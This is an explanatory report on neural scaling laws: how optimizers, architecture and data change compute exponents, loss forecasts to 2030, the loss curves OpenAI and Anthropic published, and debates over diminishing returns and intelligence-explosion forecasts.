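An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which averages gradients over a fixed number of recent steps, typically about ten. Ferbach and colleagues designed ADANA, which averages over more steps as training proceeds, covering roughly the last t/8 steps at step t. A damping factor keeps the accumulated noise from destabilizing training.

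In runs of up to 2.6 billion parameters, a tuned AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage tended to grow with model size. The paper calls this a 40% gain in efficiency, which corresponds to a 29% reduction in compute. A similar schedule for weight decay alone gave AdamW a gain of about 10%.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a better exponent. In linear regression on random features, a schedule of this type provably gives a larger exponent than plain gradient descent, and the best damping parameter is 1/b, where b is the spectrum exponent. The best damping parameter for the language models was 0.85, which would correspond to b of about 1.18, but Ferbach and colleagues consider its role in language models an open problem.

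The fitted exponents hardly differ between optimizers. With a single power law and a shared floor, Ferbach and colleagues found 0.074 for AdamW and 0.075 for ADANA. When they fitted a broken power law, the exponent that governs large budgets was about 0.03 for every optimizer. They describe the improvement as a "consistent vertical shift".

That description is compatible with an advantage that grows with scale. An exponent of 0.075 is 1.4% higher than 0.074. Over the 4.3 orders of magnitude in these experiments, that would raise the multiplier by about 14%, for example from 1.2 to 1.4. A difference this small could also come from slightly worse tuning of AdamW in the largest runs. Most of the experiments used small batches of 32 sequences, so the result is less certain for the large batches that developers use in practice.

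Volkova and colleagues show that separate fits can be misleading. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers and fitted the two-term law to each. AdamW's exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.38 for data, which combine to α = 0.21. For Muon, a newer optimizer, they were 0.40 and 0.27, which combine to α = 0.16. AdamW's larger α is weak evidence that it scales better, because its fitted floor was also higher, at 2.11 nats compared with 1.90 for Muon, and several of the constants changed a lot when the researchers left out a single run.

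They got more reliable predictions by fitting one set of exponents to AdamW and reusing it for the other optimizers, giving each of those just two factors, one multiplying its parameters and one multiplying its data. They fitted this law to models below a billion parameters, and it predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error of fitting each optimizer separately.

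The parameter factors were all close to 1. The data factor was 1.41 for Muon in one family of models and 2.08 in the other. For SOAP, another newer optimizer, the factors were 1.75 and 2.57. Since C = 6ND, an optimizer that needs half the tokens at every model size also needs half the compute at every budget, so a data factor shifts the curve without changing its exponent. SOAP's steps take longer, and its factor of 2.57 fell to 1.44 when Volkova and colleagues measured running time instead of tokens. These results support shared exponents, but the tests span too small a range of model sizes to rule out differences of a few percent between them.

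### Using depth better

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that changes to a transformer's architecture can raise the exponent. They studied two main changes.

The first is a "boundary operator". A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total. In deep models the total becomes so large that later layers hardly affect it. The operator rescales the total at a few points in the stack and adds back the output of the early layers. It adds no parameters and almost no compute.

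The second is growth, in which training starts with a shallower model. Between one half and four fifths of the way through, the researchers copy the middle layers, and the copies then train separately. The model ends up deep, but most of its training takes less compute because it happens while the model is still shallow.

They trained each design at several sizes on the FineWeb dataset, with budgets from 10^18 to about 10^20 FLOP. The next table gives the compute multipliers over a standard transformer. The last column converts the rise in each multiplier into a change in α, taking into account that the budgets are those of the standard model.

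| Design | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP | Implied rise in α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper and narrower shape | 1.08 | 1.08 | none |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.4% |
| Deeper shape with operator | 1.19 | 1.34 | 2.6% |
| Deeper shape with operator and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | 4.0% |

The deeper shape only shifts the curve, while the operator and growth also seem to make it steeper. The changes in α are small, and tuning could easily hide them or produce similar ones. When Chen and colleagues trained the operator model with the best settings for the standard transformer, its better exponent disappeared, so they tuned every design separately. This sensitivity to tuning may explain why earlier studies missed the effect, but slightly poor tuning of the large standard models could also create a false one.

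One of their experiments provides evidence that the effect is real. They suggest that larger models waste a growing share of their depth, and that the operator recovers some of it. If so, the operator's advantage should stop growing when models become wider but not deeper, and they found that it did.

To test the forecast at a larger scale, they trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP, 8 times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the prediction. At that budget, the fitted curves give the grown model a multiplier of 1.8 over the standard transformer, and extending them to 10^25 FLOP gives 2.7.

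This is good evidence that the grown model's curve continues, but weaker evidence for the multiplier, because the standard transformer's loss at that budget is extrapolated. On the published Chinchilla curve, a multiplier of 1.8 at this budget lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats. An error of 0.03 nats is large by comparison, even though it favors the new method. The model also matched an estimated score for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, but Chen and colleagues call this comparison indicative only, because the two models used different data.

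### What feature learning adds in theory

A larger change in the exponent appears in a model simple enough to solve. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, started from one-pass regression with fixed features and let training strengthen the features that help most. If the relative smoothness s of the target is below 0.5, the exponent for training time rises from 2s to

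4s/(1 + 2s).

For a very rough target this is almost double. For a target with s above 0.5, feature learning doesn't change the exponent.

The compute exponent rises less than that, because the model can only reweight the features it started with, which leaves the model-size exponent at 2sb. Combining the two exponents by the usual rule gives

α = 4sb/(2 + b(1 + 2s)), instead of 2sb/(1 + b).

With b = 1.5 and s = 0.1, feature learning raises α from 0.12 to 0.16. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 80 times the compute instead of 320, and the compute advantage over fixed features grows ninefold for each thousandfold increase in compute.

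Bordelon and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on artificial functions and on images. In many cases, they could predict from the untrained network's spectrum how the loss would fall as the network learned features. This helps explain why real networks had scaled better than the fixed-feature theory predicted. But this doesn't give developers a comparable new gain, because ordinary language models already learn features.

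### Better data

A developer can change the spectrum most directly by changing the data. In theory this can alter the exponent, since one component of a mixture can determine how the whole mixture scales. The best-known result of this type comes from Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who studied data pruning, the removal of less useful examples from a training set. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), using the right measure to choose which examples to remove can make the error fall exponentially instead of as a power law.

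Results for web text are much less dramatic. Chen and colleagues repeated their runs on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text. The filtered corpus improved performance on test questions by a constant multiplier, and the advantage of grown models over standard ones was similar on both corpora. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which the compute efficiency of most older web corpora differed by at most a factor of 3. The newest dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

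A constant multiplier can still be large. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs with public text collections, both from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained the pairs with up to 10^19 FLOP. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to a much larger, heavily filtered web crawl. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

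Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Some of the gain may therefore come from text in the corpora that resembles the questions. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in the scores.

A comparison at one compute budget can't show whether the multiplier grows with scale. Patel and Han suspect that the multiplier from better data shrinks. A small model has little capacity, so poor text harms it a lot, while a large model can absorb poor text and still learn from the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times. They add that much of the work on model design has made large runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.

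In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) report that changing the data does change exponents, but they mean different exponents. They trained small transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They first trained some of the models on simulated jets of other kinds, in varying mixtures.

Without this earlier training, the best amount of data for the final task grew as C^0.48. After training on ordinary jets alone, it grew as C^0.47. When the mixture also contained jets from the decay of hypothetical heavy particles, it grew as C^0.78, and the best model size grew only as C^0.22. With that mixture, the best use of ten times the compute is about six times as much data and a model 1.7 times as large.

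These exponents describe how to divide the compute. Like Chinchilla's even split, they fix only the ratio of α_N to α_D, which is about 3.5 here. With that ratio, α could be 0.08 (if α_N is 0.35 and α_D is 0.1) or three times as large. Uslu and colleagues did find that the better mixture lowered the loss at every model size and helped larger models more. The added jets were more varied and also more similar to those in the final task, so we can't tell from the experiment which property mattered.

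### Progress that depends on scale

If some methods help more in larger runs, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain a 2024 estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They first tested individual improvements in small transformers, such as new activation functions and ways of normalizing the layers. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch to transformers, these improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

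They then compared how LSTMs and transformers scale. LSTMs, the standard before transformers, are recurrent networks that read text one token at a time. With a loss floor of 1.9 nats, the exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a transformer without the main improvements since 2017, and 0.093 for a modern transformer.

The modern transformer's exponent is 39% higher than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows quickly, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 nats to 29-fold at 4.4 nats. Gundlach and colleagues treat the two transformers' exponents as equal, but even the 0.004 difference between them would multiply the modern transformer's advantage over the other by 1.9 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

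Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, the curves give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. This is the product of three factors: 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7 from replacing Kaplan's division of compute with Chinchilla's, and 2.6 from improvements that don't depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

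The factor of 3.7 is an example of how a poor scaling recipe can look like a poor exponent. Under Kaplan's rule, the amount of data grows only as C^0.27. In Chinchilla's published law, the data penalty then falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076), about half as fast as on the optimal curve. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 46 at 10^25. The network is the same in both cases, and only the rule for enlarging it differs. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule its developers used.

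The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters and a context length of only 128 tokens, and the target budget is roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. With the losses at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total falls to 485 if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. LSTMs might also scale better if they were tuned as much as transformers have been.

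Measured progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, assuming that this design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, it doesn't rise at all, since the multiplier is always 2. (The assumption may be wrong, because Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with the budget.)

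This matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed. Such forecasts often start from the past growth of algorithmic efficiency. If much of that growth required larger training runs, efficiency would grow more slowly with fixed compute.

Davidson accepts the argument but expects the correction to be small, because he thinks AI companies compare each new model with a recent one. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the 2026 methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller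 model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times.

The exponents above suggest how large the correction might be. If compute triples between two models, a 4% better exponent inflates the measured gain by less than 5%, and even the difference in exponent between LSTMs and transformers inflates it by only about 50%. But the compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and over that period the same difference would inflate the gain by a factor of about 400. Gundlach's large effect and Davidson's small one are compatible because Gundlach measures from a design more than a decade old and Davidson from the previous year's.

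Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures for old and new methods at the same budget. Fixed compute could also slow progress in a way his correction doesn't include. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may never discover methods that help only in runs larger than their compute allows.

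## Forecasting the loss from further scaling

The compute exponent α gives the value of one doubling, but a forecast also needs the number of doublings to come. Developers get them by running more operations and by using each operation better. Suppose that over some period the operations in a training run grow by a factor g, and that better methods and data add a compute multiplier m. Then

L_future = E + (L_now − E)·(g·m)^(−α).

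Using the formula takes four steps:

1. Work out how many operations money, chips, power and data would each allow. The smallest of these sets g.
2. Estimate m for the budget the developer will actually use, since a multiplier measured in small runs may not hold in large ones.
3. Shrink today's reducible loss by (g·m)^(−α) and add the floor back.
4. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs. A fit that raises the floor also raises α, so the two have to change together.

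### The supply of doublings

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, close to the 4.1-fold annual growth for notable models between 2012 and 2023. If growth is 4.5-fold a year, compute doubles 2.2 times a year, and a training run at the end of 2030 would use about 410 times as much compute as one at the end of 2026.

Whether that is possible depends on the starting point, which may be lower than most outsiders assume. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, four years of growth at Epoch's rate lead to 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP.

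Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the power supply would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, and that chip production would allow a larger one. The power limit is about 11 doublings above 10^26 FLOP, and the growth trend would use fewer than nine of those doublings by 2030.

A rough check on power gives a similar answer. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and, by Lu's conversion, used an average of 3.5 megawatts for a year. A run of 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP at the same efficiency would need 3.8 gigawatts for a year. If developers get eight times as many operations from each joule by then, the run would need about 470 megawatts for a year, or 1.9 gigawatts for three months. The largest campuses planned for a single AI company in 2026 draw about 1 gigawatt.

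Data is a tighter limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 10^26 FLOP is a model with 0.9 trillion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. At 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP, it is 18 trillion parameters and 370 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of public text, with a wide margin of error. Developers on this path would run short of fresh human text around 2030 and would have to reuse text, generate it or train on other kinds of data. If none of these worked, they could still enlarge the model, but the loss from limited data would remain.

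Money may run out earlier. If the price of an operation halves every two years, a run in 2030 that uses 410 times as many operations as a $100 million run today would cost about $10 billion.

### A forecast to 2030

This example starts from a loss of 0.76 nats on program code, roughly the level of OpenAI's newest models. The floor for this code is unknown. The Chinchilla floors of 1.69 and 1.82 nats can't be used because they apply to other text and are higher than any of OpenAI's losses on code. The example assumes a floor of 0.5 nats, which leaves 0.26 nats of reducible loss, and uses the published Chinchilla exponent, 0.154.

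Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over 11 years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by 4.5-fold annual growth in operations gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which removes 31% of the remaining reducible loss each year.

| End of year | Effective compute, relative to 2026 | Reducible loss (nats) | Loss (nats) | Fall during the year |
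|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 0.260 | 0.760 | |
| 2027 | 11 | 0.179 | 0.679 | 0.081 |
| 2028 | 127 | 0.123 | 0.623 | 0.056 |
| 2029 | 1,400 | 0.085 | 0.585 | 0.038 |
| 2030 | 16,000 | 0.059 | 0.559 | 0.026 |

The annual fall shrinks by two thirds between 2027 and 2030, although effective compute grows as fast as ever.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Loss at the end of 2030 (nats) |
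|---|---|
| None | 0.559 |
| Operations grow 4-fold a year | 0.563 |
| Operations grow 5-fold a year | 0.555 |
| No further gains from methods or data | 0.603 |
| α = 0.120 | 0.581 |
| α = 0.178 | 0.546 |
| Floor of 0.4 | 0.481 |
| Floor of 0.6 | 0.636 |

The difference between 4-fold and 5-fold growth in compute changes the forecast loss here by less than a hundredth of a nat. Moving the floor by a tenth of a nat changes it ten times as much, although people argue mostly about how fast compute will grow.

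A developer can narrow this forecast by measuring the slope of the loss curve in training runs near today's budget. The slope gives the product of α and the reducible loss, which is 0.154 × 0.26 = 0.040 in the example. If the floor is 0.4, the reducible loss is 0.36 nats, so α has to be 0.111 to give the same slope, and the loss in 2030 is 0.523. If the floor is 0.6, α has to be 0.25 and the loss is 0.614. Holding the slope fixed narrows the range from 0.155 nats to 0.091. Outsiders have to use the wider range because no developer has published the slope for its current models.

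The inputs g and m also depend on each other, because Davidson notes that some improvements help little or even hurt at small scale. If the supply of operations stopped growing, methods that help mainly in larger runs would contribute less, so the row with no further gains isn't the worst case.

### OpenAI's loss series

Laboratories rarely publish the losses of their large models. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them for the company's base models, which have not yet had the reinforcement learning that turns them into assistants. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor, or equivalently a predictor, of a large body of data. Pachocki concludes that the loss is the quantity to track and proposes it as a basis for shared safety standards.

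The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives several of the middle values to three decimal places. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) compares the later values.

| Model | Loss on held-out code (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
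| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 |
| o3 | about 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| Newest models, late 2026 | below 0.8 |

A loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 40%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after the base model was finished and from the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is large. There is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

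Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to these points for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, leaving out the unreleased model. The first line falls by 0.022 nats a year until it meets the second in February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 nats a year. That is a drop of about 0.12 nats in the nine months from February to November, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before.

The steeper rate was estimated from only a few models, and the researchers used the same data to choose the date of the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a broader METR estimate of four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted.

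METR's steep line is a poor basis for a forecast. Extended from 0.76, it would cross the assumed floor of 0.5 after 20 months and reach zero before the end of 2031. Under a power law with that floor and α = 0.154, matching the line's first-year drop of 0.156 nats would take 380 times the effective compute. In the forecast above, effective compute grows 11-fold in 2027 and the loss falls about half as fast as the line. This slowdown would look like a setback on a chart of loss against time, even if the scaling law held and compute grew as forecast.

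### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic answered within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He published Anthropic's own curve alongside OpenAI's.

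That curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes a sharp drop in loss at the November model. Like OpenAI's curve, it has a flat stretch. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss.

The heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures the loss on its own data and in its own units. One company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict. A tokenizer that cuts code into longer pieces also gives a higher loss per token for equally good predictions.

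Both problems also affect the slopes in nats per year. If one company's tokens are 10% longer, its loss falls by 10% more nats per token for the same improvement. It is safer to compare the ratio of each company's recent slope to its own earlier slope, because the unit cancels. These ratios differ somewhat between the two companies. According to a METR update reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

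### Why the series does not reveal an exponent

Both charts have time on the horizontal axis, whereas α relates loss to compute. We can calculate how much compute a fall in loss corresponds to if we assume an exponent and a floor, but the answer varies enormously with those assumptions. The next table gives the results for a fall from 0.91, GPT-4's level, to 0.76.

| α | Assumed floor (nats) | Growth in effective compute | Doublings |
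|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 37× | 5.2 |
| 0.154 | none | 3× | 1.7 |
| 0.120 | 0.5 | 45× | 5.5 |
| 0.154 | 0.5 | 19× | 4.3 |
| 0.154 | 0.6 | 73× | 6.2 |
| 0.154 | 0.7 | 3,400× | 11.7 |

The second row takes an exponent from a fit that includes a floor and applies it to a curve without one, so it is a mistake rather than an estimate, though an easy one to make. The exponent in the third row comes from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which was also measured on the company's own code. The floor from that fit is in bits per word and doesn't carry over to this series. This series' floor can't be higher than the newest losses, since no model can go below it, but that rules out none of the floors in the table.

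Even if OpenAI published the FLOP for each model, a line through the points would not give α, because the methods changed from model to model. Suppose operations and methods each contributed a factor of 4.4 to the 19-fold growth in the fourth row. Plotting the loss against operations alone would then give an exponent of 0.31, twice the true one. Measuring α requires several models of different sizes trained with the same methods and data.

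Raschka would still like to see the plot with training FLOP on the axis, which would serve a different purpose. Readers could use it to tell whether the developer has improved its methods, giving a new model a lower loss than an old one at the same FLOP, or has only moved further along the same curve by using more compute.

On the curve with α = 0.154 and a floor of 0.5, GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 1.8 times GPT-4's effective compute. If OpenAI used much more than that, either the curve is too optimistic for this code or the training run went badly. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it used, which we would need to know to test the curve.

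### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

If METR's steep line ended at 0.76 in November, it began near 0.88 in February. With α = 0.154 and a floor of 0.5, effective compute would then have grown only 1.7-fold in the three years after GPT-4 and 11-fold in the next nine months. With α = 0.05 and no floor, the factors are 2 and 18. In the forecast, effective compute grows 11-fold in a normal year. Compared with that, OpenAI's pace was somewhat fast in 2026 but extraordinarily slow in the previous three years. An explanation of the bend therefore has to account for the flat part of the curve as well as the steep part.

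In *gw's Shortform*, a reply to the METR analysis, gw (2026) argues that METR should have included a delayed scale-up as the null hypothesis for the bend it found, though gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model known as Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used a stock of chips that had grown in the meantime. gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, which leaves time for a few, possibly overlapping, scale-ups.

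The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is about what compute growth alone would predict. At 4.5-fold a year, compute grows 20-fold in two years, and the drop corresponds to a 19-fold increase with α = 0.154 and a floor of 0.5. The agreement is partly luck, because that floor is a guess and two years of better methods should have raised effective compute further. With a floor of 0.7, OpenAI's effective compute would have grown 3,400-fold since GPT-4, or about 9-fold a year. That is close to the long-run trend, so there would be little overall shortfall to make up, but most of the growth would still come in 2026.

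If the explanation is right, most of the acceleration is temporary, because a company can release a backlog only once. After that, the loss should fall as fast as new operations and methods allow.

Better methods probably contributed in any case. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, who thinks gains in compute efficiency, more than compute itself, are a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. McCandlish's disclosure is the best evidence that better methods mattered. If frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic can't have lowered its loss simply through enormous training runs. But McCandlish described only Anthropic's models, and OpenAI may have relied more on scale. His figures also don't show that methods improved faster in 2026 than before.

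Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out sample is small. The sample's size matters less because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would move all the losses in the same direction and leave most of the trend intact. A bias that favors recent models would distort the trend more, and could arise in several ways.

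The graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, a concern Mowshowitz mentions. GPT-4o uses a newer one than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the newer tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 nats per token is equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale. Loss would then have fallen during the stretch that looks flat. The earlier rate would rise from 0.022 to roughly 0.036 a year, and the acceleration would shrink from sevenfold to about fourfold. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain a drop in 2026.

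Ord has also objected to the use of code, because recent models train on more of it and could improve on code without improving much elsewhere. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested a version of this objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured the losses of their base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that the choice of code created the bend. But OpenAI used a single dataset from one company, whereas each of Ivanov's collections combined three datasets, and the correlations between single datasets were not always as strong.

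Release dates may also exaggerate the bend. METR plotted models by release date, but the delay between training and release varies. If a developer finishes two base models a year apart, then releases the first after nine months and the second after three, the releases are only six months apart, and the loss appears to fall twice as fast as it did.

Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, on different data, which is evidence against the bend in OpenAI's curve being purely an artefact. Anthropic's curve steepened less, as one would expect if part of OpenAI's bend came from a backlog or from a quirk of OpenAI's measurements.

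### The claim that scaling is reaching its limits

Twelve days before OpenAI published its series, a panel of experts gave a gloomier view in the five-yearly assessment of the field for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that the approach is now short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

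The claim that "scaling is reaching its limits" could mean that each doubling now removes a smaller share of the reducible loss, or that doublings are becoming scarce and expensive. The panel's reasons, data and cost, support only the second meaning. A shortage of compute or data would reduce the number of doublings a year while the scaling law still held. The gain from each doubling would shrink, even if chips were free, only if α changed or the loss approached its floor.

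OpenAI's losses fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years after GPT-4, so whatever was scarce had not stopped pretraining progress by then. The loss had barely moved in the almost three years up to GPT-5.2, and if the series had ended there, it would have looked like strong evidence for a limit. If gw is right, that plateau came from one company's failed runs. A flat curve from a single developer is therefore weak evidence that further scaling can't lower the loss.

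The panel's concern about supply could still be right despite the faster fall, because a backlog of chips and research can hide a shortage for a year or two. On the path to 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP, fresh text runs short only around 2030, and the hundredfold rise in the cost of a run is still to come. The panel wrote that AI is "not yet paying its way", and investors who agree may not finance that rise. Local opposition could also limit power. Constantin reports that in early November, US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

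The panel's expectation of smarter algorithms and smaller models also fits McCandlish's figures. A developer that reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP has shown that better methods can replace a great deal of compute, but it also has up to 11 doublings left before it reaches Epoch's power limit for 2030. With α = 0.154, all 11 doublings would remove 69% of its reducible loss without any further improvement in methods.

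## What a lower loss is worth in capability

A model with 69% less reducible loss predicts text much better, but a user can't tell from that figure what new things the model can do. The scaling law predicts only loss. Predicting ability also requires knowing how loss relates to success at tasks, which researchers have measured only roughly.

### Why a percentage has no fixed value

The same percentage cut in loss can improve prediction by quite different amounts. At a loss of 6 nats, a model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of 0.25%. Halving the loss to 3 nats raises that probability to 5%, a factor of 20. Halving the loss again, to 1.5 nats, raises the probability to 22%, a factor of 4.5.

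A fall of 0.1 nats in the loss always multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 1.105. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens matter little to the user. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether an argument is correct, and that a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 50% to 90%. The average loss falls by 0.01 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.006 nats. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model gave every token 0.6% more probability, but users would not notice that change.

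A model with a very high loss can also be very capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. Nobody would build such a model except to get around a rule that limits perplexity, but subtler versions would be harder to detect.

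### A million times the compute

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling yields little improvement for the resources it uses. On the compute curve that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, lowering the loss from 6 to 3 nats takes a million times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With α = 0.05, compute then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Data has to grow as about the 11th power, and parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some power of the result they want, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

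Neither improving methods nor a floor on the loss weakens the argument much. Ord used an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 each year, but he points out that they lower the constant and leave the power unchanged. Some architectural changes may raise α, but by about 4% at best in the 2026 study of depth, which would hardly alter a 20th power. Kaplan's exponent came from a fit without a floor. Adding the floor raises α, but it also puts Ord's target out of reach, because the published floor alone is 87% of Chinchilla's loss.

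Ord also questions how impressive the leaps between models were. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. People could easily see the difference each time, but in most fields they would expect a visible difference from 70 times the resources. At α = 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute removes 19% of the loss.

The argument is strong on how much compute a lower loss requires, but much less informative about what a lower loss is worth. Treating the reciprocal of the loss as "accuracy" is a convention. Measured by the probability of the correct token instead, the same millionfold increase in compute would improve the model 20-fold. Ord accepts that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than its technical metrics. He notes that if financial returns rise quickly enough with quality, each extra dollar could earn more than the last,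 which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can.

### A feedback loop with weak returns

Diminishing returns also matter for recursive self-improvement, the process behind a software intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies. But he estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. He argues that as ideas become harder to find, keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace.

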